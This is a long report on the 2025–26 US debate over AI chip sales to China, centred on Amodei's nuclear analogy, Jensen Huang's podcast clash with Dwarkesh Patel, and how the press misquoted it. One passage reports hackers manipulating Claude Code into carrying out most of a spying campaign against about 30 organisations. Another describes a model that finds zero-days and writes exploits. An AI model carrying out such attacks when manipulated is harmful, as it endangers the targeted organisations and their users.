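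Both sides accept that China wants to replace American chips, but they disagree about how sales affect that effort. ITIF expects sales to slow it by taking customers and revenue from Chinese chipmakers. Amodei expects the Chinese state to fund it regardless, so American sales would only add to China's compute in the meantime. Both effects are probably real. Which matters more depends on how many chips China would buy and how soon Chinese chips could replace them.

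### Anthropic's case in the Senate

Anthropic had presented a fuller and calmer version of the case to a subcommittee of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 2 December, seven weeks before Davos and six days before Trump announced the H200 sales. In that testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant "controllable factor" that could let China close the gap in AI.

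Chhabra listed three resources that a country needs to lead in AI: energy, talent and compute. The word "controllable" matters because China is strong in the first two and Washington can do little about either. China added more than 400 gigawatts of net generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States, and it produces far more graduates in science and engineering. It lags meaningfully only in compute. Chhabra said that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that the volume produced was probably around a hundred times larger. He based these figures on what Commerce Department officials had told Congress in June.

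He also supplied the premise missing from Amodei's essay. He said national security laws can compel Chinese companies to share data and cooperate with the armed forces and intelligence services. Under a doctrine called military-civil fusion, the Chinese government channels commercial AI into military use. If that is right, screening customers gives limited protection, because a civilian buyer may have to help the military later.

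Chhabra praised the Trump administration for promoting an American tech stack abroad, but wanted all of its models, chips, data centres and applications to be American. "America should not power China's AI stack," he said. He feared a repeat of 5G mobile networks, where, by his account, Western suppliers filled the gaps in China's technology until subsidised Chinese companies could push them out. He thought the Chinese Communist Party would accept other countries becoming addicted to Chinese products but would never let China become addicted to theirs.

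He made four recommendations:

- Keep strict controls on AI chips. He welcomed the decision to withhold Nvidia's Blackwell chips and asked the administration to hold back "H200-class chips" too.
- Tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, together with allies. Buyers can stockpile or smuggle finished chips, but a full set of equipment is much harder to copy and gives a country lasting production capacity.
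- Stop Chinese companies from getting around the rules by renting compute, using American models over the internet or setting up subsidiaries in third countries.
- Agree with allies on voluntary standards for trustworthy AI, including testing before release and published safety reports.

To show that the danger was no longer speculative, Chhabra described a spying campaign that Anthropic had detected in September 2025. Hackers whom the company linked to the Chinese state had manipulated Claude Code, its programming tool, into attacking about 30 organisations, and the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work on its own. The campaign is good evidence that AI can already help a state attack others, but the hackers used an American model and needed no imported chips, so it is poor evidence for chip controls and fits his third recommendation much better than his first.

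Chhabra said that if AI kept advancing at its current pace, Americans would come to see looser chip controls as a mistake on the scale of admitting China to the World Trade Organization. By late January, with the H200 rule in force, his chief executive, Dario Amodei, was comparing chip sales to selling nuclear weapons.

### The White House, Nvidia and the press

The White House and Sacks sided with Huang. They argued that China would find it harder to overtake the United States in chips if it depended on American technology, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban*. An anonymous source told Bloomberg, in a report quoted by Brussels Report, that officials also expected Huawei, Nvidia's main rival in China, to be able to make a few million Ascend 910C chips in 2026. In June 2025, the US estimate for that year had been only 200,000. If the new figure was right,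 Chhabra's hundredfold advantage in volume was shrinking fast, and so was the head start in Amodei's fourth premise.

The same officials had found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72. Huawei's system combines 384 chips and Nvidia's 72, so Huawei needs about five chips to match one of Nvidia's. That is close to Chhabra's estimate of a fourfold gap per chip. The officials' case for selling therefore depended mainly on how many chips Huawei could make.

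Nvidia still maintained that restrictions backfire by encouraging China to build its own alternatives, according to eWeek. The company could also point out that Blackwell and Vera Rubin remained off limits, which left China with a chip that Nvidia had introduced more than two years earlier. Amodei thought that even chips a step below the best would help China considerably if it bought enough of them.

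Much of the press coverage was about money. PC Gamer suggested that Anthropic was presenting a commercial worry as a security concern because nobody listens to a company complaining about lost revenue. It noted that Anthropic has competitors and ambitious forecasts to protect, of $70 billion in revenue and $17 billion in cash flow by 2028. That gives the company a commercial motive, but it does not show that the security concern was a pretence. TechRadar wrote that Nvidia had already invested over $10 billion in Anthropic, though the money had only been pledged at that point. eWeek was more careful and wondered whether the deal would still go ahead.

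Good Morning America's *AI CEO warns governments and companies of bad actors using the tech* (2026) reported that Amodei called on 27 January for an embargo on selling chips and data centres to China. He told Axios, in remarks quoted by Finviz, that "we need to cut off the supply chain" to give the United States time to deal with the dangers of AI properly.

### February: Amodei meets senators

On 10 February 2026 Amodei made the case to senators, meeting the Republicans on the Banking Committee and then, in private, Elizabeth Warren, its leading Democrat. Warren had opposed the H200 decision in December, saying it risked "turbocharging China's bid for technological and military dominance", in a statement quoted by ITIF. After the meeting she told reporters that she and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, would introduce a bill to ban the sale of certain AI chips to China. Related proposals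 were then before Congress, Axios reported.

| Bill | What it would have done | Where it stood on 10 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act (House) | Ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for two years and let the White House add other countries | Cleared the House Foreign Affairs Committee in January, despite opposition from Sacks |
| Warren-Banks bill (Senate) | Serve as the Senate version of the AI Overwatch Act and give Congress some power to block chip exports | Announced but not yet introduced |
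| GAIN AI Act | Make chip companies fill American orders before exporting to China and other "countries of concern" | Opposed by the White House in 2025; Warren called her new bill a "re-work" of it |
| Chip-tracking bill from Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican | Track advanced chips to prevent misuse by foreign adversaries | Warren said she would join it |

Accounts of the GAIN AI Act differ. The December 2025 Washington Post opinion piece *Trump's Nvidia decision puts spotlight on fight over chip exports* described it as requiring 30 days' notice to Congress before the Commerce Department approved any sale of high-end AI chips to China, and letting Congress block the sale. Congress had nearly included the act in that year's defence bill. The two descriptions may refer to different drafts. A rule that puts American buyers first would allow exports whenever domestic supply was ample, but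 a right to block would let Congress refuse them even then, for any reason.

For the H200, the power to block sales would have mattered most. A ban on Blackwell would not have covered this older chip. The administration was already withholding Blackwell from China, so the ban would mainly have stopped Trump from reversing that policy for two years. The January rule already required exporters to certify that they were putting American buyers first. The tracking bill dealt with chips diverted to unauthorized users, not with sales the government had approved.

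Even the toughest of these measures fell well short of the total ban Amodei wanted on chips, chipmaking tools and data centres for China. Allowing sales once American customers had been served, for example, would make no sense if the chips were like nuclear weapons for North Korea. But the bills had support from both parties against the wishes of a Republican White House. Warren said that selling the chips was "bad in the short run and worse in the long run" and that a strong bipartisan showing was key.

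The Republicans who spoke to Axios after meeting Amodei were more reserved on the subject. Thom Tillis of North Carolina instead agreed with Amodei that Congress would have to replace the states' AI laws if it overrode them. Mike Rounds of South Dakota said that Amodei and Huang disagreed over chip sales to China but both wanted the United States to lead in AI.

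## 15 April 2026: what Huang and Patel said on the podcast

Patel had interviewed Amodei in February 2026 and argued the opposite of what he later argued to Huang. He asked why China and the United States should not both have a "country of geniuses in a data center". Amodei answered that two rivals with such AI might end up in something like a nuclear standoff, but less stable, because each could believe that its own AI would win a fight. He expected countries to eventually negotiate rules for powerful AI, and wanted democracies to be "holding the stronger hand" when they did. Patel objected that engaging with China in the 1970s and 1980s had made more than a billion people better off, even though the government stayed authoritarian. Amodei said it was fine to sell authoritarian countries cures discovered by AI, but not chips and data centres.

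Two months later Patel, still undecided about chip sales to China, switched sides and played devil's advocate against Huang. The discussion of China runs for 37 minutes, more than a third of the episode. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* complained that almost none of Huang's earlier interviewers had really raised the subject. Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's newsletter, remarked that Patel rarely debates a guest this way.

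### Claude Mythos Preview

Patel's first example was Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that Anthropic had announced on 7 April and was withholding from general release. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had within a few weeks found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities (security flaws that a program's developers don't know about), including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

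To attack a system, a hacker also needs an exploit, the code that takes advantage of a flaw. Earlier models were poor at writing them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a repeat of a test on flaws in the Firefox browser. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to look for serious flaws overnight and had a complete exploit by morning. The company had not trained the model specifically for this work. The skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision, so other labs should expect equally capable models to have it too.

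*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, also called the model a step up over earlier ones and reported significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Epoch AI, a research group, gathered results from about fifteen cybersecurity tests and judged the model a major advance in developing exploits.

Anthropic restricted the model because attackers could use it as well as defenders. More than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched, and Carlini and colleagues wanted developers to secure the most important systems before similar models became widely available. They expected such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but thought attackers might benefit first if labs released the models carelessly. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) added in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop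 exploits* that they had worried most about the model's ability to combine small exploits into a complete attack.

Anthropic therefore gave the model to eleven launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Nvidia was one of the eleven, so Huang's company had access to the model Patel asked him about. The decision was voluntary. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) notes that it did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's internal rules for dangerous capabilities. In October Anthropic widened access to qualifying security professionals, who could also apply to use a successor, Claude Mythos 5.1.

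Patel asked whether it would threaten American security if Chinese labs and the Chinese government had the chips to train such a model and run millions of copies. The example made Amodei's concern more concrete because Mythos Preview already existed, whereas in January Amodei had relied on a forecast of AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners. But breaking into computers falls far short of destroying a city, so the example supports restricting chips much better than it supports the comparison to nuclear weapons.

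### Huang's case that China already has enough

Huang answered that China did not need Nvidia's chips for this. He said Anthropic had trained Mythos Preview on a small amount of "fairly mundane capacity", and that China had plenty of the same. He gave no figure for the capacity used to train the model. He thought China had 60% of the world's production of mainstream chips (most of which are not AI chips), half of the world's AI researchers, and abundant energy.

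Huang told Patel that because China had so many resources, treating it as an enemy was probably not the best way to make the world safe. He called China an adversary and wanted the United States to win, but he thought it essential that American and Chinese researchers talk to each other and that the two sides try to agree on "what not to use the AI for". He said such talks were "glaringly missing" and blamed the American attitude towards China. He did not say what an agreement should forbid or how either side could check that the other was keeping it. He also did not explain why the United States would have to sell chips to talk, although he evidently thought that treating China as an enemy made talks harder.

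Mythos Preview itself did not alarm Huang. He said that finding bugs is "what AI is supposed to do", and he expected security start-ups to use thousands of AI agents to monitor each powerful one. Those start-ups would need open models, many of which come from China. He therefore thought it would be "extremely foolish" to let the world split into open models that run only on foreign technology and closed models that run on American technology.

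Patel agreed that China could eventually train a model like Mythos. He was concerned about who would get there first. He cited estimates that Chinese factories, without the most advanced machines, can produce only a tenth of the computing power that the United States has. Because American labs have more compute, he argued, Anthropic could reach this level first and hold the model back for a month while American companies fixed their software. (Anthropic had in fact said it did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally at all, though it hoped to offer similar models once it had better safeguards.)

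Patel added that compute would still matter once China had such a model, because a million automated hackers are more dangerous than a thousand. Anthropic's tests partly support both men. Carlini and colleagues found the OpenBSD flaw by running Mythos Preview on that system a thousand times, for less than $20,000 in total. More compute allows more such searches, but at that price a country with the model could afford many of them even with far less compute than the United States.

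Huang replied that the United States "should always be first" and should always have more compute. But he thought Patel's scenario would work only if China had no compute. Otherwise the question was how much compute China needed to build a dangerous model, and he said it had already reached "that threshold and beyond". He didn't say where the threshold was. If such a threshold exists and China has passed it, additional chips add little danger. Patel later rejected the idea of a threshold.

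Huang argued that China could manage with older chips because AI calculations run in parallel, so a developer can make up for slower chips by using four or ten times as many if it has the electricity. He said that the United States needs efficient chips because it is short of power, whereas China has so much energy that efficiency hardly matters, and even has fully powered data centres standing empty. He added that China's 7 nm chips are essentially equal to Nvidia's Hopper generation, on which developers had trained most of today's models.

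Patel asked whether China could make enough of these chips. Huang said Huawei had just had the largest year in its history and had shipped "millions". Patel then said China's HBM2, an older type of high-bandwidth memory, might deliver data almost ten times more slowly than the newest type. "Huawei is a networking company," Huang answered, meaning it could link many chips into one large computer, as Nvidia does. Linking chips combines their memory speeds, but it also takes more chips, and Patel doubted China could make enough. Huang added that most progress in AI had come from better algorithms, and that China's many researchers were inventing very good ones because they were short of compute. He thereby conceded part of Patel's case, that the shortage is real.

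### The five layers

Huang told Patel that he misunderstood AI, which is "a five-layer cake". He never listed the layers on the podcast, but Huang (2026), in *AI Is a 5-Layer Cake*, had described them on Nvidia's blog in March. From the bottom up, they are:

1. Energy, which limits how much AI anyone can run.
2. Chips, which turn energy into computation.
3. Infrastructure, meaning the land, buildings, cooling, power supply and networks that combine tens of thousands of chips into one machine.
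4. Models, including those for biology, physics and robotics as well as language.
5. Applications, such as self-driving cars and tools for drug discovery, which is where Huang thinks AI creates economic value.

He wrote that every successful application depends on all the layers below it. He had also presented the scheme at Davos in January, according to NVIDIA's *‘Largest Infrastructure Buildout in Human History’*.

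On the podcast, Huang used the layers to argue that plentiful energy can make up for weaker chips, and also that the United States should aim to win every layer. For the chip layer, he feared that a new DeepSeek model would come out first on Huawei's hardware, which he said would be "a horrible outcome for our nation". He reasoned that if developers tune the best open models for Chinese chips, people in the Middle East and the global south who download them will get the best results on those chips.

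Patel doubted that this would tie anyone to Huawei, since American labs already run their models on several companies' chips. "I am the evidence," Huang replied, saying that developers create models on Nvidia's hardware and that the models run best there. When Patel gave Anthropic as a counterexample, Huang said that switching takes a lot of work. His argument is good, but it applies more to small users than to large ones. A leading lab can pay engineers to adapt a model, while a company that downloads one may have to use whatever hardware the model already runs well on.

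Patel then asked how American hardware would help if Chinese companies used it to build the next Mythos first and found all the flaws in American software. Huang replied, "It's not good. So let's not let it happen," but did not say how. Patel also asked why Huang assumed that Huawei would replace every chip Nvidia did not sell, given that Huawei's 910C had only a half to a third of the H200's performance. Huang said that Chinese companies "use twice as many".

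Patel granted that China might eventually make more chips than anyone else, but thought the next few years were critical because models were becoming capable of cyberattacks. Huang replied that this made it all the more important for developers everywhere to build their models on American technology during those years. Patel asked how that would prevent a Chinese lab from attacking. "There's no guarantee either way," Huang conceded. He then asked why Patel wanted the chip layer to lose an entire market to benefit another layer, and why he was so fixated on "that one company", presumably Anthropic.

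The five layers are a reasonable description of the AI industry, but they don't answer Patel's concern. Huang counted a lost market as a loss for one layer, to set against gains in the others. Patel was worried about harm outside the industry, such as to hospitals and banks whose software has flaws. To weigh that harm against the lost market, Huang would have had to say how large he thought each was.

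### "Lunacy"

Patel brought up Amodei's comparison about 77 minutes into the episode, just after Huang asked why anyone would want the United States "to give up the world" by leaving such a large market. He paraphrased Amodei loosely, with Boeing, rather than the Americans who defend the sales, boasting about the casings. Patel said it was "like Boeing bragging that we're selling North Korea nukes" in casings it had made, as if that somehow helped the American technology stack. He then made the point in his own words: "Fundamentally, you're giving them this capability."

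"Comparing AI to anything that you just mentioned is lunacy," Huang said.

Huang gave no reason and did not mention Amodei, though Patel had just named him. He also objected to a slightly different comparison, between AI itself and nuclear weapons, whereas Amodei had compared selling AI chips to selling nuclear weapons.

Patel immediately tried a milder version. He said AI is like enriched uranium because it has good and bad uses, and "we still don't want to send enriched uranium to other countries." Huang started to ask who was sending any, and Patel explained that the uranium stood for compute. This made the comparison more precise, since Nvidia sells chips, not AI models, and a chip is an ingredient of something dangerous in roughly the way enriched uranium is. Huang called it "a lousy analogy" and "an illogical analogy," again without explaining what was wrong with it.

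Patel then dropped the analogy. If compute can run a model that finds and exploits unknown flaws in all American software, he asked, "how is that not a weapon?" Huang did not dispute this but said the solution was dialogue with researchers, with China and with every other country, "to make sure that people don't use technology in that way". He also wanted the United States to stay ahead, with "mountains" of Nvidia's newest chips. Finally he returned to the five layers and said it was "just a fact" that the country could not win the long-term race in chips if it conceded China's entire market.

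Huang's call for dialogue makes sense only if the capability is dangerous, so on that point he was close to agreeing with Patel. They disagreed over what to do about it. An abundance of chips in the United States could help if defenders used them to find and fix flaws faster than attackers could exploit them. Huang's earlier remarks about AI agents that guard other agents suggest this kind of defense, but he did not make the connection himself. He said having more chips at home was good for the United States but did not explain how it would stop an attack by someone with fewer.

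### Cars, phones and electricity

Patel said the main question was how selling chips now would help the United States win in the long term. He said Tesla had sold extremely good electric cars in China for years, and Apple extremely good phones, but neither had locked in its customers. Chinese manufacturers now dominated both markets. Huang said Nvidia was different because developers write software for its platform, and half of those working in AI are in China. Patel replied that American developers also write for Nvidia's platform, but their companies still use other chips.

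Huang took this as a prediction that Nvidia would lose the Chinese market whatever it did. "You're not talking to somebody who woke up a loser," he said, and called the idea a "loser premise". He argued that a driver can buy one brand of car today and another tomorrow, but "computing is not like that." He cited x86 and Arm, the processor families behind most personal computers and phones, as platforms that are hard to replace because people have built so much on them.

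This was one of his better arguments, but it answered only half of Patel's example because Huang said nothing about phones. An iPhone is a computer with its own software platform and millions of developers, so it is much more like an Nvidia chip than a car is. When Patel offered to move on, Huang told him he didn't have to and said, "I'm enjoying it."

Huang then accused Patel of arguing from "childish" extremes, as though giving China any compute at all would mean losing everything. Patel said this was not his view. He did not believe in a critical threshold, but thought any additional compute helps because a lab with more can train a better model. Huang asked him to acknowledge in return that any additional sale is good for the American technology industry. Patel would not agree to that if the chips were used for models that can carry out cyberattacks. The technology "is not a nuclear weapon",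 he said, "but it enables a weapon of a kind."

Patel then dropped the literal comparison but kept the more modest claim that chips help people make something harmful. Huang replied that the same logic could be used to object to microprocessors, DRAM (ordinary computer memory) or electricity. All are needed to run a dangerous AI model, but nobody would call them weapons.

Patel pointed out that the United States restricts the technology for making the most advanced memory. Huang said that American companies sell a lot of memory and ordinary processors to China, "and I think it's right." Both can be true because the rules depend on how advanced a product is and what it can do. Huang's parallel shows that a product's usefulness in making a weapon is not enough to justify a ban, but not that an advanced AI chip is more like ordinary memory than like the restricted technology.

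### "A chip that they can make themselves"

Patel returned to whether AI is different and whether the United States should try to keep China from reaching such capabilities first. Huang said America could control whether it stayed ahead, since it had plenty of compute and researchers and was racing as fast as it could. Patel replied that the United States is ahead in nuclear weapons but is still unwilling to send enriched uranium abroad.

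"We're not enriched uranium," Huang said. "It's a chip, and it's a chip that they can make themselves."

That was the first specific reason he gave against the uranium version. If a buyer can make the same thing at home, refusing to sell achieves little. This argument concerns whether export controls work and leaves open whether chips are dangerous. It would apply equally to uranium if the buyer had its own enrichment plants. It also depends on China making enough chips of similar quality. When Patel asked why Chinese companies would then want to buy Nvidia's, Huang said, "Because our chips are better."

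He then asked Patel to acknowledge that Huawei had had a record year and that many other chip companies had gone public, and Patel did. Huang added that conceding a country with about 40% of the world's technology industry harmed American security, "all for the benefit of one company". The growth of Chinese chipmakers fits his claim that they gain when Nvidia cannot sell, but it is weaker evidence that they can supply everything Nvidia would have.

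Patel told Huang that two of his statements seemed incompatible: that Nvidia would beat Huawei in China because its chips were far better, and that China would do exactly the same things without Nvidia's chips. Huang saw no contradiction. "In the absence of a better choice, you'll take the only choice you have," he said.

Huang's reply explains what Chinese companies buy, since they can prefer Nvidia's chips and still buy Huawei's when they have to. But Patel was asking what they could do with the chips. He argued that better chips provide more compute, which produces a better model. If Nvidia's are better, a Chinese lab that gets them can build more capable AI than it otherwise would.

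Huang tried to rebut that reasoning by saying that Nvidia's chips were better because they were easier to program. This does not help his case much, since a lab whose engineers spend less time on programming can also build better models. He then stopped defending the distinction and said, "And of course we're going to send them compute. So what?"

He then argued that the United States would get enough in return. Chinese developers would keep working on American technology, and when their models spread to other countries, they would run best on American chips. This position is more consistent than the claim that sales make no difference, and it needs no threshold, but it requires Huang to show that the benefits outweigh the danger. As his one historical example, he said that policies like those Patel was advocating had driven the American telecommunications industry out of most of the world,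 but he named no policy or company. In the Senate, Chhabra had drawn the opposite lesson from 5G.

Patel asked Huang to set aside the benefits and say whether he accepted that there was a potential downside. Patel said it would have been very bad if China had been able to build a Mythos-level model earlier and use it widely. Huang described a different downside. Chinese chipmakers would have the world's second-largest market to themselves, grow large there and develop their own ecosystem. Chinese open models would then spread that technology abroad until it surpassed America's. Patel trusted Nvidia's engineers to make those models run well on Nvidia's chips. "We're going to do our best," Huang said, but he thought AI involved much more than that kind of tuning.

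### Fear of AI, and the limits of Huang's position

Huang later returned to the nuclear comparison unprompted, this time objecting to its effects. "If we scare this country into thinking that AI is somehow a nuclear bomb", he told Patel, everyone will hate and fear AI, and that will not help the United States. He drew a parallel with warnings that AI would replace radiologists. A radiologist's job is to care for patients, he said, and reading scans is only one part of that. If people confuse the two and stay away from radiology school, the country will not have enough radiologists.

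Public fear may well be harmful, but a comparison can frighten people and still be accurate. Huang explained exactly what he thought the pessimists had got wrong about radiology. He did not identify a similar mistake in the nuclear comparison, beyond saying that Patel's premise was extreme and that life does not go "from zero or infinity".

Huang said nobody was advocating "all or nothing", "meaning we ship everything to China at all times." He said the United States should have the best technology, have the most of it and get it first, but that American companies should also compete around the world. Earlier he had said that Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, was for the United States, and had asked for a "more balanced" regulation that would let Nvidia win abroad. The H200 rule, in force since January, already came fairly close to what he was asking for.

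Huang did not say which chips he would keep from China or for how long. If he would hold the best chips back only to keep American companies ahead, that is industrial policy, and he could still treat chips as ordinary goods. But if he would do so partly because they could make China more dangerous, then he and Patel agreed that there should be a limit on sales and disagreed about where to set it.

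Huang also predicted that in a few years the United States would want to export its AI technology and standards to India, the Middle East, Africa and Southeast Asia. He wanted to have the same conversation again then, and expected to tell Patel that his policy had given away the world's second-largest market "for no good reason at all".

Patel replied that the prediction depended on Chinese chips being good enough to export. He argued that if Chinese factories stayed at 7 nm while Nvidia moved to 1.6 nm, customers abroad would choose Chinese hardware only when models tuned for it ran better on it than on Nvidia's newer chips. Huang disputed that the process node mattered so much. He said that Nvidia's Blackwell chips perform 50 times as well as Hopper, though the transistors improved by only about 75%. On those figures, other improvements, such as chip design, networking and software, account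 for a nearly thirtyfold gain. He also expected Chinese factories to move beyond 7 nm.

This is a serious argument that China could catch up without the best factories. But it also weakens his claim that a chip is something "they can make themselves". If most of a chip's value comes from Nvidia's engineering, Chinese companies cannot make equivalent chips just by building more factories. They would also have to match that engineering, or buy it.

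Huang finished by saying that forcing Nvidia out of China had been a policy mistake that had sped up the Chinese chip industry and made the country's AI developers concentrate on their own designs. He said it was "not too late", though the damage had already happened. Patel then asked whether Nvidia might go back to 7 nm factories to meet demand. Huang said the engineering would cost too much to make sense, but that he would use 7 nm "in a heartbeat" if the world could never add any more advanced capacity.

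## How the clip spread and how people reacted, April 2026

Patel released the episode on 15 April together with a two-minute promotional clip. According to Ray Data Co's notes on the clip, *Jensen Huang Fires Back on China Chip Ban* (2026), it opens with Patel's paraphrase of Amodei, soon reaches the words "lunacy" and "lousy", and ends with Tesla, the iPhone and Huang's complaint about a "losing mindset". The clip leaves out the preceding twenty minutes, in which Patel and Huang argued about Mythos Preview, Chinese factories and electricity.

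Patel also released a three-minute clip of Huang's positive case for selling chips to China. In it, Huang talks about DeepSeek running best on Huawei's chips and about American technology spreading abroad with Chinese models. Ray Data Co's *Jensen Huang Makes the Case for Selling Chips to China* (2026) dates the clip to 17 April, by which time reporters had already chosen their quotations.

One group of reports followed the "loser" line. On 16 April an X account called The AI Investor posted that Huang had "nearly lost his composure" in a heated debate, "despite showing tremendous patience". The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang 'nearly lost his composure'* omitted the remark about his patience, although the article itself called one of his answers "fairly nuanced". Futurism got the story from Tom's Hardware and went further, with Wilkins writing in *Nvidia CEO Loses His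 Cool at Tough Question* that Huang "blew his stack". Both articles described a chief executive snapping at a podcaster, and neither mentioned Amodei, North Korea or the dispute with Anthropic.

The "lunacy" line spread separately, largely through a Business Insider report of 16 April. Jinju Hong drew on that report for the South Korean site Digital Today, as did Ukraine's dev.ua in *Huang called it "crazy" to compare the sale of AI chips*. The Indian broadcaster NDTV ran its own version, *Jensen Huang Slams Dario Amodei's 'Nukes To North Korea' AI Chip Analogy*. "Lunacy" became "madness" in Hong's article and "crazy" in dev.ua's. Amodei had also used "crazy" at Davos, to describe the chip sales themselves.

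None of these outlets gave a view count for any of the clips, so the size of the audience is unknown. Outlets ranging from hardware sites and investors' newsletters to general news in Asia carried the story within days, which suggests that it spread widely.

### Why this exchange travelled

Huang gives many interviews, but interviewers rarely argue with him. The newsletter ChinaTalk complained about his earlier interviewers, covering more than fifteen podcasts of an hour or longer since October 2022. It was hardest on John Hamre, a former deputy secretary of defense who runs the Washington think tank CSIS. Hamre asked Huang no direct question about chip export controls and told a joke about his own brain scan. Lex Fridman's only question about China was how it had built so many incredible companies. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, asked about chip exports, but by ChinaTalk's account he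 mostly told Huang how much he agreed. Fareed Zakaria also raised the subject.

According to Noahpinion, Patel normally draws guests out and helps them explain how they see the world. So the episode was unusual for both men, and it concerned the most disputed policy of the world's most valuable company.

The clip also had two lines that made sense without context. The Pursuit, a personal newsletter, called the "loser" remark one of the most memeable quotes of the century. The journalist Kantrowitz (2026) ended *Jensen's Puzzling Logic* by assuring readers that they "didn't wake up a loser after all". ChinaTalk's writer used an AI coding tool to build a website that presented the arguments as either a high-school debate or a rap battle between Patel as Kendrick Lamar and Huang as Jay-Z.

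Of the early reports from Tom's Hardware, Futurism, NDTV, dev.ua and Digital Today, only Hong's mentioned Nvidia's investment in Anthropic, and she got the amount wrong. She wrote that Microsoft had mentioned investing up to $10 billion together with Nvidia, but $10 billion was the maximum for Nvidia's share alone.

### What the reports got wrong

In Patel's transcript, Huang says "lunacy" in reply to the line about Boeing and North Korea, and calls Patel's own uranium analogy "lousy" and "illogical". Much later, he replies "We're not enriched uranium" and says that China can make such chips itself.

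NDTV ran the first three judgments together as a single quotation and presented it as Huang's answer to Amodei, so a reader would think that "lousy" and "illogical" were about nuclear weapons. dev.ua joined "lunacy" to the much later reply and changed the wording. In its version, Huang said that Nvidia was not "enriching uranium" and that China could "eventually" make such chips. Huang had not said "eventually". He and Patel were arguing about whether China could make enough good chips now or only years later, so the added word made Huang appear to concede much of Patel's case.

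Ray Data Co's notes were the least accurate. They quote Huang as saying "Comparing AI to enriched uranium is lunacy", a sentence he never spoke, and credit the uranium analogy to Amodei. Hong never said whose analogy it was, but most readers of an article about Huang and Amodei would assume it was Amodei's. She also presented Huang's complaint about giving up the second-largest market for no good reason as a retort to Amodei, though Huang was talking about Patel's position.

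The headline that Huang called the nuclear comparison lunacy is fair, because he said it of "anything that you just mentioned", and Patel had just mentioned nuclear weapons. The mix-up over uranium does more harm, because readers who attribute Patel's milder version to Amodei will think Amodei claimed less than he did. Most of the errors also made the exchange look more like a direct fight between two chief executives, though Huang was arguing with Patel, a podcaster, and did not say Amodei's name in reply.

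### The critics

Most commentators who wrote at length thought Huang had done badly. The longest critique came on 16 April from Zvi Mowshowitz, who disclosed that he owns Nvidia shares. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, he treated the first hour as an ordinary business interview and had few complaints about it. But he thought Huang made inconsistent claims about China, saying that Nvidia's chips are far better but China has all it needs, and that sales would not affect China's computing power but would decide whether its developers stay with CUDA.

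Mowshowitz's main charge was that Huang cares only about whose chips a model runs on. He pointed out that Huang called it "good news" if a model runs best on American technology and "bad news" if it runs best on foreign hardware. Mowshowitz concluded that Huang would count it as a win if China built the best model in the world on Nvidia's chips. That conclusion goes too far, because when Patel put almost exactly that case to Huang, he said it was not good. Huang had no account of how to prevent that outcome, which is a real failing, but a less serious one than being indifferent to it.

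Others criticized Huang's motives more harshly. Dmitri Alperovitch, a cybersecurity expert, wrote that Huang's campaign against the controls was "simply all about Nvidia selling more chips worldwide". Mowshowitz, who collected such reactions, thought they were slightly too harsh. The security writer Miessler (2026), in *Jensen vs. Dwarkesh on China Chips*, accepted Huang's point about keeping a rival reliant on American technology, but argued that Huang kept repeating it because his pay depends on not hearing the other side. According to dev.ua, Huang estimates that China could be worth up to $50 billion a year to Nvidia. But Miessler's explanation assumes that Huang is wrong, so it can't persuade anyone who thinks he may be right.

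Huang's call for dialogue with China to stop people from using AI for cyberattacks drew more scorn than any of his other answers. Miessler thought it the worst moment of the interview. ChinaTalk called it "willfully naïve", recalled that Barack Obama had tried to agree limits on hacking with Xi Jinping, and judged that the truce lasted perhaps three months. Mowshowitz made the best objection to Huang's performance. He favoured talks but asked how anyone would verify the result, which Huang had not explained. He added that Chinese labs publish their models for anyone to download, so even if Beijing kept its promise, the promise would not bind North Korea.

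Huang had cited China's empty, fully powered data centres as evidence that it could simply use more of its weaker chips. Peter Wildeford, an AI forecaster, used the same fact against him, replying, "Imagine if China had the chips!" If China already has the buildings and electricity, it lacks only the chips, and it can use every one that Nvidia sells immediately. Theo Bearman made the same argument and added that American companies, by contrast, wait a long time for power, cooling equipment and permits.

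Patel had begun to say this on the podcast, and Huang answered that Chinese factories would fill the gap. That is hard to reconcile with the empty buildings, because somebody would presumably have filled them if Huawei could already supply enough chips. They may be empty for other reasons, such as poor location or a lack of customers, in which case they prove little for either side. But Huang presented them as a strength, and Wildeford's inference is the more natural one to draw from Huang's description.

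Kantrowitz, whose podcast had carried Amodei's angry reply to Huang the previous July, wrote on 17 April that Huang's answers "fell flat" on Nvidia's two most critical issues, competition and China. He noticed that the two answers conflicted. Huang had argued that China could manage without Nvidia, saying that Anthropic trained Mythos on "fairly mundane capacity". But Anthropic had built its models outside Nvidia's ecosystem, so the remark also implied that customers could produce a leading model without buying from Nvidia. Investors did not seem to care, and Nvidia's share price showed no reaction.

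Some people who were disappointed by Huang had wanted him to do well. The investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives wrote in *Huang Isn't Planning to Wake Up a Loser* that it had started out leaning slightly towards selling chips to China but came away unconvinced. It advised people to listen to the whole episode rather than the clips. Dean W. Ball, a policy writer who calls himself an accelerationist (someone who wants AI to advance quickly), said it was a shame that Huang had mostly failed, because opinion among AI policy researchers is too uniform. He wrote that a young researcher who doubts export controls finds it almost impossible to be taken seriously.

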